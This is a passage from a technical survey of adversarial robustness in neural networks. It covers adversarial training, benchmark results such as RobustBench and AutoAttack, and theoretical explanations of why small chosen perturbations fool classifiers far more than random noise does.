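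Attacks of this kind are also the basis of the most successful empirical defence, adversarial training. Madry and colleagues wrote it in 2017 as a problem with two competing goals:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer part is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer attacks each batch of images with a few steps of projected gradient descent and then updates the weights on the altered images. The trainer has to repeat the attack for every batch because each update changes which perturbations do harm. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about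 nine times as much computation as usual.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation, using their one-step attack to alter the images and giving equal weight to the losses on the original and altered images. The maxout network's error rate under attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. The attack still caused error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for two types of noise, so the benefit came from using the attack to choose the changes, not merely from varying the images.

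Adversarial training also reduced the transfer of attacks between networks but did not prevent it. Examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6 per cent of the time, and examples made for the new network fooled the original 40.9 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the 17.9 per cent with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so that figure alone does not show how well the network would resist a stronger attack.

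### Why many defences failed

Many later defences appeared to work only because the attack that tested them was weak. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of a few levels before classifying the image. The slopes are then zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Misclassified images still exist, though, and an attacker can find them by attacking a similar network without the rounding step. If a defence instead adds randomness to the network, the slopes differ each time it runs. An attack that measures them once may follow the wrong direction, but an attacker can average over many runs.

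By late 2020 there were more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it was unclear which methods worked. *RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark* introduced a public leaderboard that tests every entry in the same way to help determine which did. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

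*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives an example of how misleading a test with a single attack can be. A face-recognition network trained with a privacy defence called MID classified 95 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. With changes of up to 0.031, its accuracy was 88.8 per cent under Square, 16.9 per cent under the boundary attack and 0.9 per cent under each of the two gradient attacks. Every photograph was misclassified under at least one of the four attacks, so the network's robust accuracy was zero, the same as that of an undefended version.

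The early RobustBench leaderboard shows the same pattern for proposed defences. It tests networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 94.78 per cent on unchanged images to 0.00 per cent on changed ones. Four proposed defences fell from between 89 and 94 per cent to between 0 and 1.4 per cent. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues fell from 87.14 per cent to 44.04 per cent.

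RobustBench restricts which defences can enter because networks that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem while classifying often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust, according to its documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one defence. These can be more revealing than AutoAttack, but they take a lot of time and are impossible to standardise. Even the best-tested robust accuracy could fall if someone finds a better attack.

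### How robust are the best networks now?

AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the one researchers widely consider most reliable. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the RobustBench results for 186 adversarially trained networks and compared their ordinary accuracy with that of networks trained without attacks. The highest robust accuracies in that collection all belong to versions of MeanSparse, a 2024 method. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher robust accuracy on ImageNet for the AdvXL system.

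| Images and largest allowed change | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value (MeanSparse) | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value (AdvXL) | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.0% |

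For standard, non-random networks, the highest results published by late 2026 appear to be 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 71.0 per cent on ImageNet. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. The two CIFAR-10 figures are not directly comparable, because the network in that paper uses randomness and was tested with a different version of AutoAttack, which averages slopes over 20 runs.

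The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is now about 31 points higher than Madry and colleagues achieved. The best network still misclassifies one image in four, either in its original form or after a known change within the limit. The robust accuracy of 71.0 per cent on ImageNet is for a limit half as large, so it does not mean that networks are nearly as robust there as on CIFAR-10.

These gains usually come with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Part of the difference in the table comes from comparing different designs, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. For about half of the whole collection, Bunzel used a related design because nobody had published ordinary results for the exact one.

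### Would more scale close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. If the generated images were as good as real ones, one of these formulas would be

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. When Bartoldson and colleagues converted this remaining loss into accuracy, they found a ceiling of about 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

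The formulas helped them choose better combinations of network and data size. Their best network correctly classified 73.71 per cent of altered images, up from an earlier record of about 71 per cent, and 93.68 per cent of unaltered ones. But getting close to the ceiling would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips. This forecast goes far beyond their experiments and assumes current training methods, so a better method could change it.

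The ceiling is partly due to a flaw in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered test images that their best network got wrong and showed them to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. For 39 per cent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. An attack on a network with fewer hidden weaknesses may have to change what the picture shows, and a change of 8/255 can be enough to do that in an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

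If people also recognised every altered image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46 per cent. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but the attack targeted the network, so this figure does not measure how people would perform under an attack designed for them. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score only to 79.49 per cent. The other 1,902 mistakes, or 19 per cent of the test set, were on images that still showed the right object.

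On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off. They trained first on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. This reduced computation enough to train a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images. Increasing network size helped much more when the training set also grew. Moving from the second-smallest of their four designs to the next largest added 0.2 points of robust accuracy with about a million training images, but 2.2 points with about 13 million.

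The largest network also withstood kinds of change that it was not trained on. It was trained only against changes limited in each pixel value, yet it kept 70.4 per cent accuracy against attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 2. Its results do not contradict the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predict, because they come from different images and a smaller allowed change, and a curve still rising at 71 per cent is little evidence of whether it will flatten near 90.

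### Harmless variations of a question

Multimodal models answer questions about text and images, and there is no obvious norm for the distance between two questions. One alternative is to ask several similar questions and see whether the model gets all of them right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 simple prompts in families of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

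The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent (range 80.5 to 92.4). Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89 per cent of the time. The models could usually do the tasks, since all five reached 100 per cent when one success in four was enough.

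These variants differ from adversarial examples because they are new questions rather than tiny changes to the numbers in an image, and because nobody searched for the worst variant for each model. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the inconsistency does not come from sensitivity to the input. The prompts are not a fair sample of easy questions either, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly in four tries. This probably makes the failure rate higher than in everyday use.

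Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these tasks than with text and symbols.

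## Why can a network withstand random noise and still fail against a chosen change?

When Szegedy and colleagues tested digit classifiers, random noise had to be far larger than a chosen change to do comparable damage. Much of this gap comes from the number of inputs. An attacker can change every pixel so that all the changes move the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

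### Adding up many small pushes

If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, then adding ε to each input with weight 1 and subtracting ε from each input with weight −1 raises the score by εn. Goodfellow and colleagues attack a linear score in this way.

If the signs are instead chosen independently at random, each input is equally likely to move the score by +ε or −ε. The total change then averages zero. Each term has variance ε², and the variances of independent terms add, so the total has a standard deviation of ε√n. The chosen change is therefore √n times as strong as a typical random one. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has n = 150,528 values, it is about 388 times as strong.

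Suppose the label changes once the score falls by 100. With ε = 0.01, a chosen change can lower the score by 1,505, and even ε = 0.0007 would be enough to change the label. A change with random signs and ε = 0.01 typically moves the score by about 3.9. A fall of 100 would then be 26 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice.

The two changes both alter every coordinate by ε and have Euclidean length ε√n, so they differ only in direction. If changes are limited in each coordinate, the ratio is below √n when some weights are much larger than others. If changes are limited in Euclidean length, the ratio is √n whatever the weights, because a random direction typically has only 1/√n of its length along any given line.

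### When the decision boundary bends

Deep networks can have curved decision boundaries, unlike linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) related robustness to random noise to robustness to chosen changes for linear classifiers. A year later, *Robustness of classifiers* extended the √n ratio to boundaries that curve only slightly.

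The theorem measures how much the boundary between two classes bends by finding, at each point, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero.

Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest boundary. Draw m directions at random and let an attacker use any combination of them. The smallest change that fools the classifier then has a length of about

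√(n/m) · r,

provided that the boundaries are smooth and that κ times the distance to the boundary is at most about 0.2·m/n. Only boundaries with classes close enough to matter have to satisfy this condition. The result holds with high probability over the random directions, to within a constant factor. Setting m = 1 gives ordinary random noise and the ratio √n, and setting m = n gives the unrestricted attack.

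The condition is very strict for a single random direction. With 150,528 inputs, the balls need a radius more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. The constant factor is also much wider, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. Two-dimensional slices through three trained classifiers showed boundaries that were nearly flat except where different classes met. For one classifier, the curvature in the slice was small enough for m of about n/1000, but a slice may not show bends in other directions. The ratio can fail where a boundary bends sharply, and some untrained networks are sensitive even to random noise.

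In experiments on four trained networks, two small and two large, the average length of the smallest fooling change was within 10 per cent of the formula's prediction when m was between n/4 and n/100. An attacker confined to a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. In one demonstration, combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", added to a photograph too faintly to see, made a network label it "pineapple".

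Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise. Their bounds accurately predicted the robustness of trained image classifiers.

### Accurate, stable under noise and easy to attack

These results start from an image that happens to lie near a boundary. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains why nearly all images might lie near one even though the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

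They begin with one image at distance a from a flat boundary and a random change drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R. The changes that cross the boundary form a cap cut off the side of the ball, and the probability of landing in it is at most

½ · (1 − a²/R²)^(n/2).

This is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, when the noise is up to ten times as long as the shortest change that fools the network.

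Their full model has two classes of data. Each occupies a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the centres sit at −a and a along the first axis. The classifier looks only at the sign of the first coordinate. If a is small, the balls overlap almost completely, so one might expect many mistakes. But for data spread evenly through the balls, Sutton and colleagues prove the following:

- The classifier mislabels a point with probability at most ½(1 − a²)^(n/2).
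- The share of points that no change of length s or less can push to the wrong answer is at most ½(1 − (s − a)²)^(n/2).
- A random change from a ball of radius R leads to a wrong answer with probability at most (1 − (a/(1 + R))²)^(n/2).

When n = 10,000 and a = 0.05, the classifier mislabels at most two points in a million. A chosen change of length 0.1 can cause an error at all but two points in a million, while random changes of length up to 0.5 cause errors at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

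Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to the flat slice through its centre, so almost every point has a first coordinate close to −a or a. Such a point is on the correct side of the boundary but only about 0.05 away from it. A random change of length 0.5 typically moves the first coordinate by only 0.005.

Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled classifiers with no hidden layers, so fragility does not require depth. It does not require a steep function either, since the score of the classifier here is a single coordinate with a Lipschitz constant of 1. This classifier is fragile because the classes are close together compared with the size of the perturbations.

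Sutton and colleagues also prove that following the gradient gives the shortest route across the boundary in this model. A change that pushes one point well past the boundary will usually push other points of the same class across it too. They obtain similar bounds for other data distributions and for curved boundaries, although these bounds depend on how far the boundary deviates from a plane.

The result depends on the gap between the classes. In a variant of the model, each class fills half a ball and the flat faces touch. Typical points are then so close to the boundary that random noise often carries them across, with a probability that does not shrink to zero as n grows. Even a small gap is enough to keep random tests from revealing the weakness, though it offers little protection against an attacker.

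### The same test on trained networks

Sutton and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained convolutional networks to tell pairs of classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and also used two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient until the network's answer changed or the image had moved a distance of 5. When this attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes from balls with radii up to ten times the attack's length.

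The table gives results for images the networks had not trained on. The noise columns show the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error. The first three rows give medians over several pairs of classes.

| Images | Values per image | Attack succeeded | Noise up to 2× the attack | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
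| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | about 0 | about 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | about 0 | about 0 | 1.4% |

Even on images where noise caused errors, most random changes were harmless. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 largest random changes fooled the network, and for one picture of an aeroplane, only 4 did. As the theory predicts, noise was least effective on ImageNet, which has by far the most values per image.

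The numbers do not match the simple theorem, though. If the CIFAR-10 boundaries were flat and as far away as the attacks suggested, 2,000 random draws at ten times the attack's length should have changed the classification of at most about 0.02 per cent of images, not the observed 40 per cent. One likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction per image and so overestimated the distance. If the boundary were a third as far away, about 3 per cent of draws would cross it. Bends in the boundary could also contribute. The model explains why chosen changes are so much more effective than random ones, but it doesn't accurately predict how often noise will fool a particular network.

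### One set of errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that noise failures and adversarial examples both come from the same error set, the set of all inputs that the network gets wrong. A noise test estimates how often noisy copies of an image land in this set, and an attack searches for the point in it nearest to the original image.

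For a flat boundary, either measurement determines the other. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error is at a distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, noise of this strength has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times as far.

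Ford and colleagues checked this formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1 per cent of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from the formula most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. Given how often these networks fail under noise, we don't need a strangely shaped boundary to explain why their adversarial examples are so close.

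A related result needs no assumption about the shape of the error set. Suppose that a share μ of an image's noisy copies, less than half, are errors. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a given μ, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is largest when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary. For example, if σ = 0.1 and we want the median noisy copy to be 0.5 from any error, the network must fail on no more than about one copy in 3.5 million. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, and the evidence for the clean image comes from the experiment.

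This seems to contradict Sutton and colleagues, who found that noise rarely exposes a weakness. The results differ mainly because the amounts of noise differed. For a flat boundary on CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the shortest fooling change crosses only if its component toward the boundary is at least 5.5 standard deviations above average. At 24 times the length, 2.3 standard deviations are enough, which happens in one draw in a hundred.

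The two groups also report different effects of training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to small chosen changes. Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy. With noise of up to 1 per pixel value, accuracy on cars and birds fell from 96.7 to 88.4 per cent, while the share of correctly classified images open to attack rose from 86.1 to 98.8 per cent. For aeroplanes and cars, that share fell from 86.9 to 74.4 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 96.5 to 84.0 per cent. The results probably differ partly because the groups used different measures. An attack of length 5 is very large for CIFAR-10, so training could move the nearest errors somewhat farther away without changing the share of images on which such an attack succeeds.

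### Blur, weather and compression

Bad weather and camera faults alter images without an attacker choosing the change. Unlike independent pixel noise, blur and fog change neighbouring pixels together, so their effects need not cancel. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as these to photographs at five levels of severity. *SwordBench* (2026) used it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy from level 3, and shot noise, which resembles the grain in a dark photograph, did so from level 4. SwordBench leaves out level 5 because the object is often no longer recognisable.

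Models that answer questions about images tolerate many corruptions, but a few do serious damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models under 49 kinds of change. On MMBench, a test of visual perception and reasoning, between 64 and 91 per cent of the mild corruptions lowered a model's score by no more than one percentage point. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1 points, and turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3. The worst resampling and stretching distortions reduced scores by up to 34 points.

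Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are vulnerable to these distortions because they process images in small patches, and rearranging the pixels within a patch disrupts what they have learned. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. Strong noise can also do harm. Severe shot noise lowered the Gemma model's score by 12.9 points, compared with about 5 for the Qwen models.

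Larger models usually cope better with changes that aren't tailored to a particular model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models with such changes, including random colour shifts, overlaid shapes and ImageNet-C, and measured how often a change turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a failure rate 12.5 percentage points lower, after accounting for the amount of training data, while a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.5 points. The best model failed 10.3 per cent of the time, and ResNet50, a much smaller network, failed nearly half the time. Six people misidentified fewer than 7 per cent of images under the most disruptive overlay at every strength, while the best of the five models compared with them got about 13 per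 cent wrong at full strength.

Training a network to withstand one kind of change can make it less accurate under another. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise raised an ImageNet network's average accuracy on corrupted images from 45.0 to 52.6 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy on blurred and noisy images, but the adversarially trained network scored only 55.3 per cent on images with the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 85.7 per cent for an ordinary network.

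Accuracy can also hide changes in a model's answers. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions selected because corruption affected the predictions. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy by turning wrong answers into right ones, even as the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers became less reliable.

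### What random trials can show

If a network passes 2,000 random trials on an image without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate under that noise is below about 0.15 per cent. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a flat boundary could still be so close that a chosen change 131 times shorter than the noise would cross it. Passing a million trials would only reduce that factor to about 86. If the errors occupy a thin sliver instead of the whole region beyond a flat boundary, they could be closer still. Randomised smoothing does use random noise to prove robustness, but the proof applies to a new classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input.

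Failing a noise test is more informative than passing one. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made gradient attacks harder to run, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so this quick test would have raised doubts about them early. The test is imperfect, because an adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small chosen changes without doing better under noise.

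When nobody is choosing the noise, random trials directly measure the average-case robustness that Zhao recommends for such settings. A failure rate below 0.15 per cent may be good enough for a camera that sorts parcels. But the trials must use the noise that will occur in use. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network classified 57 per cent of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 10 per cent on the published versions of the same noisy images, which had been through JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference.

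## Does depth by itself amplify small differences?

A trained network could be fragile because of its data, its training or its layers. A network with random weights hasn't been trained on any data, so its fragility can only come from its layers. Training also normally starts from random weights. In random networks whose units can output only −1 or 1, depth turns tiny differences into large ones. Depth need not do this in random ReLU networks, although they are fragile for another reason.

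### Noise sensitive and noise stable functions

Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, study networks that map n bits, each −1 or 1, to a single output of −1 or 1. They draw an input at random, flip each bit independently with a small probability ε, and compare the network's outputs before and after the flips.

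A family of functions, one for each n, is noise sensitive if, for every fixed ε above zero, the correlation between the old and new answers goes to zero as n grows. It is noise stable if we can make the chance of a different answer as small as we like by choosing a small enough ε, with the same ε working for every n.

Parity is noise sensitive. If each of 1,000 bits flips independently with probability ε = 0.01, about ten bits flip, and the parity changes whenever the number of flips is odd. The correlation between the parity before and after the flips is 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion.

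A majority vote is noise stable. For large n, flipping 1 per cent of the votes changes the result about 6.4 per cent of the time, and flipping 0.01 per cent changes it about 0.64 per cent of the time. Weighted majorities are also noise stable, whatever the weights. A unit that adds up weighted bits and outputs the sign of the total is a weighted majority, so each unit in these networks is noise stable on its own.

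### From one layer to the next

The simplest network that Jonasson and colleagues study has n such units in every layer, no offsets, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. Suppose that two runs of this network differ in a share x of the bits entering a layer. We want to know what share of the bits leaving the layer differs.

Treat the two lists of bits as arrows from the origin. If φ is the angle between them, then cos φ = 1 − 2x, because multiplying the lists together bit by bit gives 1 where they agree and −1 where they differ. This is the same as φ = 2 arcsin √x. A unit's weights define a flat boundary through the origin, and the unit gives the two lists different outputs exactly when the boundary passes between them. All orientations of the boundary are equally likely, so this happens with probability φ/π, which gives

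g(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x.

Each unit has its own independent weights, so in a wide layer the share of units that differ is very close to g(x). We can therefore follow a difference through the network by applying g repeatedly. If the two inputs differ in one bit in a million, the shares after successive layers are about 0.0006, 0.016, 0.08, 0.18, 0.28, 0.36 and 0.41. They then approach ½, where the two runs agree no more often than they would by chance.

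The growth is fast because g(x) is close to 0.64·√x when x is small, and taking a square root halves the number of zeros after the decimal point. Starting from one bit in a trillion would delay the sequence by only about one layer.

The square root comes from the jump in the sign function. A unit whose total input is close to zero can switch from −1 to 1 after a very small change. The sign function therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the product bound on a network's steepness does not apply.

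### Bounded depth and growing depth

Jonasson and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem about increasingly wide networks. The network is noise stable if its depth stays below a fixed limit and the step from its last layer to the answer is also noise stable. If the depth grows without limit, however slowly, the network is noise sensitive for almost every draw of the weights.

The stable half of the theorem is much weaker than it sounds. Running g backwards shows that, to keep the share of differing units below 1 per cent after three layers, the inputs may differ in only about 6 bits in 100 trillion. For seven layers, the limit is a fraction of about 10^−206. No network will ever have enough inputs for a single flipped bit to fall within that limit, so for practical purposes a seven-layer network of this kind is already sensitive.

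In the sensitive case, suppose the last step is odd, meaning that reversing all its inputs reverses its answer, as in a majority vote. If the depth grows fast enough, then for any fixed input, about half of the inputs that differ from it in just one bit get the opposite answer. The same is true of inputs that differ in two bits, or in any other number short of all n. Trying a few random changes is therefore likely to find a harmful one.

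The result also holds regardless of which inputs occur in practice, so it covers black-and-white images of real handwriting, for example. This is because the first layer's random weights scramble everything about the two inputs except how many bits they differ in. The result assumes that whoever picks the two inputs has not seen the weights. Jonasson and colleagues leave open how few bits an attacker who has seen the weights would need to flip.

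### Adding biases

Practical networks usually have offsets, also called biases. A large bias can hold a unit at −1 or 1 whatever its inputs do, so biases might be expected to stop small differences from growing. Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, shows that they do not. If the biases are random and their variance is c times that of the weighted sum, the map becomes

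g_c(x) = (2/π) arcsin √(x/(1 + c)).

This is still close to a multiple of √x for small x, so small differences grow very quickly, but they level off below ½. With c = 1, they settle at about 0.21.

Averaged over networks, two inputs that differ in a single bit get different answers about 21 per cent of the time, the same rate as for two unrelated inputs. The rate is below 50 per cent only because the biases make each network give one answer more often than the other. Once we account for this imbalance, knowing the answer for one input barely helps us predict the answers for its near neighbours, so the network is still noise sensitive.

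The theorem covers depths that grow faster than log log n but no faster than e^(ρ√n) for some positive constant ρ. The lower limit is small because of the repeated square roots. For a width n of one million, log log n is about 2.6, and for a trillion it is about 3.3. The upper limit is needed because two runs that happen to agree in every unit of one layer agree in all later layers. This is extremely unlikely in any one layer, but it would eventually happen in a network with enough layers.

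### A stable part in a sensitive whole

Random weights are not needed for this effect. Consider a tree of majority votes in which each vote combines three bits and passes its result up to the next level. For bits equal to −1 or 1, the result of a vote is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the same three bits in a second run, and let ρ be the correlation between each bit and its counterpart. If we multiply the formulas for the two runs together and take the average, each product of a bit with its counterpart gives ρ, the product of all six bits gives ρ³, and everything else averages out to zero. The correlation between the two results is therefore

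(3ρ + ρ³)/4.

Since ρ = 1 − 2x, where x is the probability that a bit differs, one vote changes x to 1.5x − 1.5x² + x³. Small differences grow by half at every level because any of the three bits might flip, and a flip changes the result only if the other two bits disagree, which happens half the time.

A tree with ten levels has 59,049 inputs. Flipping 1 per cent of them at random changes the final result about 26 per cent of the time. If the same inputs were counted in a single vote, the result would change only about 6 per cent of the time. With 20 levels, the tree's result changes 48 per cent of the time, while the rate for a single vote stays at about 6 per cent.

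The tree is also easier to attack. For a random input, an attacker who can see all 59,049 bits needs to flip fewer than ten on average to change the tree's result, compared with about 97 for the single vote.

A Lipschitz constant would not have revealed the problem. If we measure an input change by summing the changes to all the bits, the whole tree has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because flipping one input changes that input by 2 and the final result by at most 2. But flipping 1 per cent of the inputs is a total change of about 1,180, far more than the 2 needed to reverse the answer.

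### How much the votes overlap

Votes in a convolutional network can share inputs, unlike votes at the same level of the tree. How much they overlap depends on the stride, which is how many positions a layer moves its filter (a small table of weights) between votes. Jonasson and colleagues study a one-dimensional network in which each filter takes the majority of three bits. The network is noise stable if the stride is 1 and noise sensitive if it is 2 or more.

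With a stride of 1, two neighbouring bits that agree keep their value in every later layer, because the vote centred on each one also includes the other. The final answer equals the value of the agreeing pair nearest to the middle of the input. In a random input, that pair is at the centre three-quarters of the time and is rarely more than a few places away. Flipping 1 per cent of the bits therefore changes the answer at most 3.6 per cent of the time, no matter how many layers there are.

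This stability is rather disappointing, because it comes from ignoring nearly all of the input. Jonasson and colleagues also study a version whose input forms a ring and whose output is a majority vote over the whole last layer. That version uses information from the whole input and is also noise stable.

When the stride is 2, neighbouring votes share only one bit, so two neighbouring bits that agree no longer guarantee an agreeing pair in the next layer. The proof of sensitivity uses a procedure that computes the network's output by reading input bits one at a time in a partly random order. It often skips bits because the votes above them are already decided. As the network gets deeper, the chance that the procedure reads any particular bit shrinks to zero. An earlier theorem shows that every function with such a procedure is noise sensitive. The sensitivity result also holds for majorities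 of five, seven or any larger odd number of bits.

A filter with random weights does not always take a majority. If one weight is larger in magnitude than the other two combined, the filter copies a single bit, possibly with its sign reversed. Layers of such filters do not amplify small differences, but with a stride of 2, the network as a whole remains noise sensitive as long as each filter has some fixed chance of taking a majority.

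### Correlated weights and spiking units

The fully connected result assumes that the units in a layer have independent weights, which training will not preserve. Jonasson and colleagues therefore also study layers in which the weights that different units give to the same input have a correlation r. They find that the network is noise stable if r approaches 1 quickly enough as the width n grows, with

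1 − r < log log n / (18 log n).

At a width of one million, this formula requires a correlation r of about 0.99, which makes the units in a layer nearly copies of one another. Two similar inputs will then usually lead nearly all of these units to the same output, and the two runs soon become identical. If r stays above zero but approaches 1 more slowly, a sufficiently deep network is still noise sensitive, so correlation can prevent amplification only when it is extreme. Jonasson and colleagues do not expect training to produce correlations of this simple form.

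Spiking networks may look like another exception. Their units add up input over several time steps, fire when the total passes a threshold, and then subtract the threshold from the total. *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) proves that a wide random network of such units usually gives the same answer when about √n of its n inputs flip.

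However, this theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, and each added layer makes its guarantee much weaker. The proof uses the same kind of square root as the map g, so the theorem agrees with Jonasson and colleagues' result for bounded depth and does not contradict their result for growing depth. In experiments with five layers, the sensitivity was lower than the bound suggested, but depth still seemed to matter more than the number of time steps.

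### ReLU layers bring inputs together

A ReLU unit has no jump, and this changes the behaviour completely. Take two inputs at an angle θ and pass them through a wide layer of ReLU units with random weights and no biases. The new angle θ′ satisfies

cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), use this formula to study very deep networks. Two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two, 53 after three and 47 after four. After 100 layers the angle is only about 5 degrees. Small angles also shrink, but so slowly that a single layer hardly changes them.

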